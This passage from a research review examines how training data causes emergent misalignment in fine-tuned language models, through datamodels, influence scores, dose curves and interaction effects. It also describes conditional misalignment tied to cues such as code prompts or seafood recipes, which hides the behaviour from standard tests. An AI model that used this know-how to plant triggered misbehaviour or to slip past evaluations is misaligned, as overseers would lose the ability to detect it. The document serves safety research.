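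Studies of emergent misalignment should divide the interaction weight by $h(1) - B_0$, the variation that the choice of examples causes. The two runs at $\rho = 1$ should use the same subset but different seeds, because squaring the result of a single run would count the noise from its seed as interaction.

### A behaviour with a threshold

A datamodel can fit random subsets well but badly mispredict the effect of removing a particular group. Saunshi and colleagues show this with a model that classifies a test image correctly only if it has seen more than half of a set of closely related training examples. If random subsets include each example with probability above one half, they nearly always contain enough of them. Removing one example then has almost no effect, but removing many leaves too few. For groups that make up a small fraction of the related examples, the ratio of the group's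 effect to the sum of its members' separate effects grows roughly exponentially with the group's size.

Suppose a behaviour requires more than 10 of 20 related examples to be present, and each example is present with probability 0.9. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the behaviour, in percentage points, after some of the examples are removed.

| Examples removed | Actual effect | Sum of separate effects |
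|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 34 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.029 |

For eight examples, the sum is too small by a factor of about 1,500. The mean squared error over random subsets would still be tiny, because the behaviour is absent from fewer than one random subset in 100,000.

Saunshi and colleagues also explain why Ilyas and colleagues saw nothing like this. If a smooth S-shaped curve replaces the sudden threshold, the probability of the behaviour is $q = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is proportional to the number of related examples present. The log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, then equal $x$, so on this scale the effect of any group of examples is the sum of its members' effects. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues fitted is close to a log-odds, and it keeps rising after the probability has levelled off near 1. Their choice to measure the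 margin may therefore explain part of the additivity they found.

This works because the S-shaped curve in the example is exactly logistic. Fine-tuning may not follow such a curve, and if either of two training examples is enough to switch a behaviour on completely, their effects don't add on any scale. Still, the explanation is a good reason to fit a datamodel of emergent misalignment to log-odds as well as to the misalignment rate.

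The probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of good and bad answers would make a better outcome than the log-odds of the overall misalignment rate, which averages over different questions. If half of the questions never draw a misaligned answer, the overall rate can't exceed 50%, and its log-odds level off at zero even if those of every other question keep rising. The log-odds are also hard to measure at low rates. With 440 answers, their sampling error is about 0.1 at a rate of 45% and about 0.5 at 1%, and they are infinite if the judge marks no answer as misaligned. Fitting each question separately would avoid this averaging but leave only ten answers per question.

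A researcher could then fit the datamodel on the log-odds, convert its predictions back into percentages and compare them with the measured rates. Experiments that vary the amount of bad data test more directly whether misalignment has a threshold.

### Fitting interactions directly

The obvious way to extend a linear datamodel is to add a coefficient for every pair of training examples, estimated from retrained models rather than from second derivatives of the query. CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, so estimating every coefficient is impossible without some assumption about which interactions matter.

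*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that important interactions are built on smaller ones. If three examples matter together, some of the pairs and single examples among them should matter too. The method fits gradient-boosted trees to the results for random subsets. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The method then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest.

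The method was developed mainly to explain which words in a prompt affect a language model's output. In that setting, testing a subset of words means masking the others and running the model once. Across four datasets, accounting for interactions made predictions roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than a lasso fit's. The method also needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

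For training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained and looked for interactions affecting 60 test images. The strongest redundant groups contained images that resembled each other and the test image. The strongest reinforcing groups often contained complementary images, sometimes from different classes. They present these results as pictures and did not measure whether the interactions improved predictions for new subsets. They also note that the rule for finding reinforcing groups sometimes selects redundant ones. The data were also limited, with less than a fifth as many runs per feature as the smallest test on prompts.

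Decision trees split the data on one example at a time, so they struggle to find an interaction whose members have no visible effect on their own. Butler and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with isolated interactions among five features. A large set of examples that are all needed to produce an effect would be similarly hard to find, since random subsets would hardly ever contain all of them.

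Heidari and colleagues make a different assumption with their tensor network datamodels. These describe the outcome with a small number of products:

$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of training groups. If all 100 groups must be present to produce 40 points, a single product is enough, $40\, z_1 z_2 \cdots z_{100}$. If any one of them suffices, two are enough, $40 - 40(1-z_1)\cdots(1-z_{100})$. A datamodel with pairwise terms represents neither of these correctly, since both involve all 100 groups at once. This form, which they call CP, has only $2dR$ parameters. A second form, the tensor train, links the groups in a chain.

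They tested both on a version of the earlier arithmetic reasoning task with 24 groups of data and nearly 17 million possible subsets. The table gives the normalised mean squared error on subsets not used to fit the datamodels.

| Datamodel | 512 training runs | 1,024 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.19 | 0.07 |

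Doubling the number of runs hardly helped the linear datamodel, so most of its error came from its linear form rather than too little data. The tensor train also best predicted the effect of removing every group that taught one relation, with about half the linear datamodel's error. But Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain strong interactions of the kind their method represents.

Their experiment with the language model Qwen2-7B is closer to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned it 96 times on documents about associations between sports and music, divided into ten optional groups. On unseen subsets, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the model's log-probabilities, a datamodel with pairwise terms explained 57%, and the CP datamodel explained 67%. Averaging several CP fits raised this to 73%. The effect of these documents therefore seems to depend partly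 on which others are present. The size of the CP datamodel's advantage is uncertain, because the percentages come from 15 splits of the same 96 runs and varied by several points between splits.

On other tasks, the tensor train's advantage was smaller or absent. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a text classifier with LoRA, simpler datamodels estimated the contributions of individual groups more accurately, averaged over different numbers of runs. In a 12-group version of the reasoning task, the tensor train was much better than the alternatives at identifying which triples of groups worked together, but no better at choosing a good training set. Modelling interactions more accurately is therefore most useful for explaining a behaviour, and may not be necessary for reducing it.

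### A block design for emergent misalignment

A literature search found no datamodel fitted to emergent misalignment. The closest work uses the retraining test to check a ranking. *Concept Influence* (2026) does this for several datasets that induce misalignment. Paulo and colleagues did it for the career advice, and they acknowledge that their scores can't reveal interactions between types of examples.

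Fitting a datamodel to 6,000 individual examples would be a poor way to fill this gap. The dataset has about 18 million pairs, too many to estimate an effect for each. Even a linear datamodel may have almost no signal to fit. If the examples contribute equally and additively to a total of 40 points, the rates after fine-tuning on random halves have a standard deviation of only 0.26 points, well below the sampling error on 440 answers.

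Dividing the examples into 20 blocks of 300 makes both problems manageable. There are only 190 pairs of blocks. If the blocks contribute equally, each adds 2 points, and the rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across random choices of blocks.

Each fine-tuning run would include each block with probability one half, independently of the others. Suppose the seed and the sampling of answers together add noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and there are no interactions beyond pairs. A regression on 1,000 runs would then estimate the 20 block effects with a standard error of about 0.3 points and the 190 pairwise effects with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Those runs would take a lot of training, but far less than leave-one-out retraining would need.

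With 190 pairs, some estimated interactions will look large by chance. An interaction would have to be about 2 points, as large as the effect of one block, to stand out reliably. Many weak interactions can still be detected by averaging them. Suppose the rate follows $40\,(1 - 0.8^k)$, where $k$ is the number of blocks present, so that each extra block adds less than the one before. The average interaction between two blocks is then about −0.24 points. That is too small to stand out in any single pair, but the average over all 190 would be roughly six standard errors below zero.

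A researcher could fit linear, pairwise and tensor network datamodels to the same runs, holding back 200 runs to test how well each datamodel predicts the rate and its log-odds. If the linear datamodel predicts as well as the others on one of these scales, the effects of the blocks are close to additive on that scale. A tensor network with five products has 200 parameters for 20 blocks, fewer than the pairwise regression has, and could pick up interactions among many blocks.

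The way examples are assigned to blocks determines which interactions the design can detect. If the assignment is random, every block contains a similar mixture, and the results mainly show how the misalignment rate depends on the amount of data. Redundancy between common kinds of bad advice would appear as a negative average interaction, but the results would not show which kinds were involved. If the blocks instead group similar examples, such as advice that recommends lying or advice that wastes money, the results can show whether one kind of bad advice substitutes for another or depends on it. Neither method can detect interactions within a block, because its 300 examples are always present or absent together. The design therefore can't distinguish a block whose entire effect requires two particular examples together from one whose 300 examples each add a little.

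The share of blocks in each run also matters. If any two of the 20 blocks are enough for full misalignment, a run that includes each block with 50% probability almost always has enough, and the design would find no effect of any block. Some runs should include each block with 10% probability, which gives two blocks on average. Standard errors from these runs are about 1.7 times as large as at 50% for single blocks and 2.8 times as large for pairs. Every run should also have the same number of training steps, or a second set of runs should vary the steps separately.

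## How unequal examples are within a dataset that causes misalignment

Some pieces of bad advice cause more misalignment than others, but the differences are gradual, and even low-scoring advice can make a model misaligned. Most of the evidence comes from the career-advice experiments, whose published rates also allow a rough test of additivity.

### Removing a fifth of the dataset

Paulo and colleagues applied the retraining test to three of the wrong-advice datasets, on careers, education and car maintenance, removing a fifth of the 5,900 examples each time. The table gives the results for OLMo 3 7B on the career advice.

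| Fifth removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

The classifier is WildGuard, a language model trained to flag unsafe requests and answers. It labels all the bad advice as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by the probability it gave to that label. Ranking this way changed the rate much less than ranking by influence score did. Ranking by length or training loss had little or no effect. The two kinds of influence score, EK-FAC and gradient cosine similarity, gave similar results on all three datasets, though EK-FAC did slightly better.

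The results don't seem to depend much on the researchers' having computed the scores from the same 44 questions they later used to measure the rate. When they computed the scores from only half of the questions, the rankings worked about as well on the full set. Scores based on a single kind of question, such as those about the model's own views, also predicted misalignment on the other kinds.

### Training on a small part of the dataset

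Paulo and colleagues found that training on 5% of the career advice, or 295 examples, was enough to make the model misaligned. A random 5% gave a slightly higher rate of misalignment than the full dataset. A high-scoring 5% gave a rate of up to 60% and a low-scoring 5% about 20%, compared with less than 5% before any fine-tuning.

Training on 1% of the examples produced little misalignment, probably mainly because the training was so short. With 16 examples per update, 59 examples allow only four updates, and the learning rate was set to rise for the first ten. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the top-scoring 1% recovered most of the misalignment, and the bottom 1% hardly raised it. They suggest that between 1% and 5% of the dataset does not actively increase misalignment.

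These results cover only the two ends of the ranking, so they could come from a dataset with a few strong examples, a few that counteract them and a large uniform middle. To check, the researchers sorted the examples by score, split them into ten equal bins and trained a separate model on each. The top bin gave a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom bin about 20 points below. In between, the rate mostly fell as the score fell, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking also produced a gradient, usually a shallower one.

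### Why a few culprits can't explain the misalignment

The misalignment probably didn't all come from a small group of examples, such as 100 of the 5,900. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores only lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, when it should have removed nearly all the misalignment if most of such a group were in that fifth. If the scores had instead scattered the group at random, the ten bins should have given similar rates, but the top and bottom bins differed by about 40 points.

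The low-scoring examples are the clearest evidence against this account. A model trained only on examples from the bottom of the list should have stayed aligned, unless some of the examples responsible for misalignment were there too. Since the ten bins do not overlap and even the lowest gave a rate far above 5%, the dataset contains at least ten separate sets of 590 examples that can each make the model misaligned. Someone could still find 59 examples that are sufficient to cause most of the misalignment when repeated, but they are not necessary, because many others would have the same effect if those 59 were deleted.

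The formula for the influence score helps explain why an example with a low score can still be harmful. Where the average training loss is lowest, the gradients of all the examples' losses sum to zero. The formula multiplies each gradient by the same inverse Hessian and the same query gradient, so the influence scores also sum to zero. Unless every score is zero, some must be negative, even if each example would cause misalignment by itself. A negative score means that giving the example more weight would make the model less misaligned than the current mixture does. This argument holds only roughly in the career-advice experiments, because a single pass through the data may not reach the lowest loss, and cosine similarity rescales the gradients.

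### What the influential advice looks like

The ten highest-scoring examples include some absurd answers. One tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study only outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Another tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead a research team at NASA. One of the ten lowest-scoring answers gives a business analyst moving into sales the fairly sensible advice to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends. Another of the lowest-scoring answers offers a beginners' course to an engineer who asked for advanced ones.

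Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. An example's influence correlated moderately with its wrongness and overconfidence. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence score did. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

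Low-scoring examples may teach the bad advice itself less effectively, which would explain part of the difference. After training on the lowest-scoring fifth alone, the model's misalignment within the training domain was slightly below 80%, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. Some of that drop could also come from the shorter training.

The link between an example's influence and how wrong it is can hold even though Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. They compared whole datasets, using GPT-4o, whereas the influence scores compare examples within one dataset, using a much smaller model. An obviously wrong answer might have more influence when most of the other answers in its dataset are milder, even if a dataset made up entirely of obviously wrong answers isn't the most harmful.

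### Differences between models

An example's influence depends on the model being trained as well as on the example's text. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, and for each model, removing the top-scoring fifth of examples left a lower rate of misalignment than removing the bottom-scoring fifth. But the models ranked the examples differently. On the car advice dataset, the rank correlation between scores was 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models, and on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

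Retraining gave similar results. For OLMo, the gap between removing the top fifth of training examples and removing the bottom fifth was generally wider when the examples were ranked by OLMo's own scores than by another model's. The same was true of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another model's scores still worked to some extent, but scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage. A list of the most harmful examples for one model is therefore a less reliable guide to which examples to delete for another.

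### Do the effects add up?

Paulo and colleagues did not measure interactions, but their published rates are enough to test additivity. The test below is an inference from those rates, not a finding of the study.

Fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points, from under 5% to about 45%. If the effects were additive, a random fifth of the examples would account for a fifth of this increase on average, however unequal the examples were. Removing a random fifth should therefore have lowered the rate by at least 8 points, to about 37%, but the measured rate barely changed. Training on a random 5% should have raised the rate by only about 2 points, but it produced as much misalignment as training on the full dataset.

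The results of removing examples by score don't fit an additive account either. If effects added up, the top fifth would contribute 5 points of misalignment and the bottom fifth about −10, so the middle three fifths would have to contribute about 45 together. That is an average of 15 each, three times as much as the top fifth. This contradicts the experiment with ten bins, in which higher-scoring examples generally caused more misalignment.

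The missing 8 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of twelve runs would have a standard error of only about 2 points.

Training length is a more serious alternative explanation. Removing a fifth of the data also cuts the number of updates from about 369 to 295. If shorter training raised the misalignment rate by 8 points, it would hide the effect of removing the examples. The researchers tested this by repeating some of the remaining examples until the number of updates matched. The gap between removing high-scoring and low-scoring examples stayed about the same. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because repeating an example may also strengthen its effect. The test is also better evidence about the gap between those two removals than about the misalignment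 rate after a random removal.

The scale of measurement doesn't seem to explain why the effects are non-additive. Paulo and colleagues report that their results look the same with the judge's average rating in place of the misalignment rate, so the cut-off at a rating of 3 isn't the cause. Using log-odds makes the mismatch worse. If the misalignment rate was 5% before fine-tuning and the effects added up in log-odds, removing a random fifth of the examples would lower the rate to about 32%.

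The effects could still be roughly additive near the full dataset. Suppose the top fifth contributes 5 points, the bottom fifth −10, and the other three fifths a total of 5. These contributions would fit all three results from removing a fifth, including the result that removing a random fifth changes nothing on average, because they sum to zero. But a sum of zero explains none of the 40 points, as in the invented dataset where any 5 examples are enough.

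The rate may depend on the average quality of the advice rather than the amount. Removing a random fifth of a list of numbers barely changes its average, while removing the highest or lowest fifth changes it more. If the full rate were the average of a separate rate for each fifth, the removals would imply about 65% for the top fifth and 5% for the bottom. Assuming that a random tenth gives about 45%, the top bin gave about 65%, as predicted, but the bottom bin gave about 25%. Averaging therefore describes the strong examples better than the weak ones. It describes only the rates and doesn't identify which examples substitute for which.

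A smaller experiment also doesn't match what additive effects would predict. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and measured a misalignment rate of 18.7%. The ordinary conversations alone caused no misalignment, so if effects were additive, removing a random half of the mixture would lower the rate to about 9.4%. The measured rate was 13.9%. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap is larger than the sampling error, but they report only one rate per condition, so differences between training runs could account for some of it.

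The same experiment gives further evidence that some bad examples cause more misalignment than others. Removing 6,000 examples by EK-FAC score left 1,751 pieces of financial advice in the dataset, and the misalignment rate was 12.2%. Removing examples by a ranking based on the model's internal activity left slightly more of the advice, 1,942 pieces, but the rate was only 6.1%. The advice that the EK-FAC ranking missed therefore seems to have been more harmful.

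### Telling bad examples apart from good ones

Many attribution experiments start from a dataset that is half benign. A method can do well on such a dataset just by telling good examples from bad ones, so the results are weaker evidence about differences among the bad examples. In the career-advice study, for example, WildGuard's ranking changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC's did when the dataset mixed good and bad advice, but it had little effect when all the advice was bad.

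*Concept Influence* used four datasets. Half of each was benign, and the other half was extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, and a judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". The researchers then removed training examples by score and trained again.

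The main change was to use a concept-based query, which measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with the trait. A query built from the probabilities of particular answers can favour training examples that share words with those answers. A much faster version, the vector filter, computes no gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates that direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 1,170 seconds with the full method.

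Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the trait score in every setting, and concept-based scores always worked better than ordinary influence scores. The vector filter was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed on the mathematics dataset. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a model with a higher "evil" score than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, *Concept Influence* reports a rise from about 1% to about 10%.

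That tenfold rise may come partly from removing benign examples, so it doesn't mean that a few examples caused all the misalignment. Half of the full dataset was benign, while the selected examples were probably mostly bad. Training on an equally large random sample of bad examples would separate the effect of removing benign examples from the effect of removing weaker bad ones.

The concept-based and ordinary influence scores also disagreed about many individual examples. Their correlation was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the datasets and weaker on the medical advice dataset. Two rankings can therefore both pass a retraining test while disagreeing about which examples cause the misalignment. This would be expected if many bad examples were interchangeable, but the methods could also disagree because one is less accurate.

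### Scoring groups of examples

Grouping similar examples makes a ranking easier to interpret, but it doesn't by itself show how the examples interact. *Concept Influence* forms groups with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. All the training examples that activate a feature form a group, and one example can belong to several groups. For a question about violent revenge, groups about legal terms and tax relief ranked high on ordinary influence scores, whereas groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression ranked high on the concept-based scores.

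The researchers then removed whole groups from the opinions dataset, starting with the most influential, and trained again. The concept-based ranking worked better here too, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the examples. But a group's score was the sum of its members' influence, which assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. The groups were also large. The most influential fifth of the features covered about 70% of the training examples.

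Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, looks for groups of examples in preference data, but it studies a different behaviour from emergent misalignment. After training on 378,000 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

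To rank the pairs, the researchers took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in internal activity between the new, harmful answers and the earlier refusals. They then computed the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair and measured how closely it aligned with that average. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (8% of the data) and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. In the career advice, by comparison, removing the top 20% eliminated only about an eighth of the misalignment.

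The cause therefore seems much more concentrated in the preference data than in the career advice. One might expect this, because every piece of career advice is meant to be bad, while most preference pairs have nothing to do with harmful requests. Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%.

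Xiao and Aranguri also removed data by source. Twenty language models had written the answers, and dropping every pair with an answer from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because removing data by source probably removed many more pairs. If the twenty models had contributed equally, over a third of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of those four. Which four models ranked worst also depended on the ranking method.

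Goodfire looked for groups without choosing a behaviour in advance by comparing many test prompts with training pairs and clustering both by similarity. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had learned to answer. Some training pairs in one cluster rewarded compliance, but the pairs in the other rewarded refusal, so they should have taught the opposite of what the model learned. Similarity to a prompt doesn't measure what a cluster does when the rest of the data changes, and Goodfire did not retrain without each cluster.

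Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the results of *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), describes a method for predicting which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. On a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9 with what the model learned. The method also traced unexpected behaviours, such as flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions, to particular clusters of examples. Changing the data or the training only partly removed this flattery and a tendency to invent web links. Some of the cause may lie outside the clusters, or the interventions may have been too weak.

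### Content and form

An example's effect may depend on how its content combines with its wording and format. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced misalignment to features inside the model and then to the kind of text that activates them. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on harmful medical, legal or security advice, producing misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. They used sparse autoencoders to compare each model with one trained on good advice and look for features that had become more active. Common themes among these features included manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

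They tested about 30 features per model by artificially strengthening them in models fine-tuned on good advice. About a fifth of the features induced misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, higher than any rate from fine-tuning on bad advice. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused, so here too, ranking the features could not replace intervening on them.

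These features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which may help explain why so many different examples can cause misalignment. If bad advice mostly strengthens features the model already has, examples on different subjects could be interchangeable. Vetter and colleagues did not score the fine-tuning examples, so their results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

Instead, they searched a million web documents for text that activates the features, and found recurring themes of villains, domination and harmful acts. The link is correlational, since nobody has shown that these documents taught the models the features. The documents come from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data.

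Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The researchers turned them into answers to invented prompts, cleaning up the text but keeping its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on these answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. When Gemma 3 27B was fine-tuned on 1,000 of these pairs, its misalignment rate reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent.

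The content also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs from random documents, Gemma 3 27B's rate of misaligned answers was only 4.0%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The experiments do not separate the effects of the question-and-answer format and a language model's phrasing. Testing human-written answers to the same prompts, in the same format, would help separate them.

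## How misalignment changes with the amount and mix of bad data

A dose curve shows how the misalignment rate changes as the number or share of bad examples in the training data rises. If the effects of examples simply add together, the curve is a straight line. Most published curves bend sharply, and the same fine-tuned models can produce quite different curves on different test questions.

### What the shape of a dose curve shows

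Let $m(n)$ be the average misalignment rate after fine-tuning on $n$ bad examples drawn at random from a set of $N$. The last step of the curve, $m(N)-m(N-1)$, equals the average leave-one-out effect. The average step, $[m(N)-m(0)]/N$, equals the average Shapley value. These two averages are equal if the curve is straight, but they can differ greatly if it bends.

A bend in the curve also shows that examples interact. The change in slope from one step to the next, $m(n+2)-2m(n+1)+m(n)$, equals the average interaction between two examples when $n$ others are present. On average, examples are redundant where the curve flattens and reinforce one another where it steepens. A straight curve is weaker evidence that examples don't interact, because redundancy between some examples can cancel reinforcement between others.

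The table gives four invented curves. In each, the full set of 6,000 bad examples adds 40 points, and $x$ is the fraction of those 6,000 included in the training set.

| Curve | Formula | Rate at 5% | 50% | 90% | 100% | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $40x$ | 2 | 20 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Saturation | $40(1-e^{-20x})$ | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Threshold near half | $40/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$ | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
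| Threshold near the full dataset | $40x^{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 14 | 40 | 400 |

Single-example scores at the full dataset reflect only the right-hand end of the curve. As with the invented datasets earlier, even exact scores are therefore close to zero if the effect has saturated or if the dataset is far past a threshold. If the dataset is only just past the threshold, the scores sum to ten times the total effect.

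Researchers often keep the dataset the same size and vary the share of bad data by replacing benign examples with bad ones. If the effects of the examples add up, the misalignment rate still follows a straight line, because each replacement changes it by the same amount on average. But a bend in the curve may now come from interactions among the bad examples, among the benign ones, or between the two kinds.

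### Insecure code mixed with benign chat

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat. The models then answered eight standard questions, 100 times each. In a second test, they answered the same questions with a coding prompt that told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the misalignment rates, averaged over the questions and at least three seeds.

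| Model | Test | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Coding prompt | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Coding prompt | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, the misalignment rate stays almost flat as the share of insecure code in the training data rises to 90%. The original 2025 study of emergent misalignment found a 20% rate in GPT-4o trained only on insecure code. If the effects of training examples were additive, a 90% share should give a rate of about 18%. Training may have differed between the two studies, but a gap this wide suggests that the rate rises steeply somewhere above a 90% share.

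With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rises by about 1.1 points for each percentage point of insecure code up to a 20% share, but by only 0.04 points for each percentage point from 20% to 90%. Scores computed on the 90% mixture would reflect the slower increase and miss nearly all of the effect. The rate may rise again above 90%, since the original study measured 65% for pure insecure code with prompts that evoked coding.

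The averages also hide differences between questions. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on some questions, including one that offers the model a single wish, peaks at a middle share of insecure code and then falls. Seed noise is unlikely to explain this pattern, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for peak and trough did not overlap. On other questions, misalignment appears abruptly once the share passes a threshold.

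A curve that rises and then falls shows the kind of reversal that, as explained earlier, no order-preserving change of scale can make additive.

### How benign examples change the effect of bad ones

Benign examples seem to suppress misalignment that bad examples would otherwise cause, rather than just reducing it by taking their place. Training on a mixture with 10% insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the standard test. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the original study had detected misalignment from a comparable amount of insecure code without any benign chat.

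This is an interaction in the sense defined earlier. Let $B$ be the insecure code in the 90% mixture and $G$ the benign chat. Suppose $B$ alone would give a rate of about 20%, while $G$ alone leaves the rate at zero. The interaction is then roughly $0.4 - 20 - 0 + 0$, or about −20 points. The benign chat has no effect by itself but greatly lowers the rate when combined with the insecure code. Some of this could be because a rate can't fall below zero, but that would not explain the questions with a peak.

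Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss on bad examples either by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere or by tying the bad behaviour to a cue such as code. Shifting it everywhere would probably also make the benign answers less likely and so raise the loss on them, while tying it to a cue avoids this. On this account, benign examples train the model to behave well when the cue is absent, but don't stop it from behaving badly when the cue appears.

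Their experiment with recipes supports this explanation. They fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish or seafood. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rate for matching questions without the sea theme was 0%. The difference was less clear for GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

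The order of training also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign chats, its misalignment rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so about 38% of the training data were bad. Judging by the table, a shuffled mixture with a similar share of bad data would give a rate above 22%.

### Why the shape depends on the query

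If a cue controls the misalignment, a query measures it only to the extent that the test questions contain the cue. For the 90% mixture, a query would capture almost no misalignment to explain with influence scores if it used the standard questions, but a lot if it used the coding prompt. An investigator who knows nothing about the bad data may not think of a prompt that contains the cue.

Benign chat hides the effects of insecure code better than those of bad advice. Rosser and Lee's mixture with risky financial advice gave a misalignment rate of 18.7% without any special prompt. The reason may be that several of the standard questions ask for advice and so already contain the cue that a bad-advice dataset teaches.

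Test questions can also differ in how similar the model's internal activity on them is to its activity on the training prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) measured this overlap before any narrow fine-tuning. The overlap could explain why the fine-tuned model's answers were more aligned on some questions than on others.

### Good and bad answers in the same field

Benign examples may have a different effect when they come from the same field as the bad ones, because no obvious cue separates them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers within a single field, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice in its training data was subtly wrong. With code, it took 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild.

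They also tracked a feature in the model's internal activity that responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this feature makes GPT-4o misaligned. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The model can therefore change gradually inside before the share of bad data reaches the threshold where the misalignment rate rises. A smooth query based on such a feature would give a different dose curve from the judge's verdicts, and probably different influence scores.

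Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used a similar design for code, finance, health and law. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were incorrect. In finance, health and law, moral alignment worsened noticeably only when more than 75% of the examples were incorrect. With code it did not worsen. They nevertheless warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% incorrect data, which contradicts their graphs and abstract.

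For health advice, this threshold is far above the one Wang and colleagues found with the same model and number of examples. The testing method may explain some of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. If 20% of a model's possible answers to a question are misaligned, this test will usually miss them all, and the measured rate will jump only when a misaligned answer becomes the most probable one. The test can therefore create a threshold that random sampling would not show.

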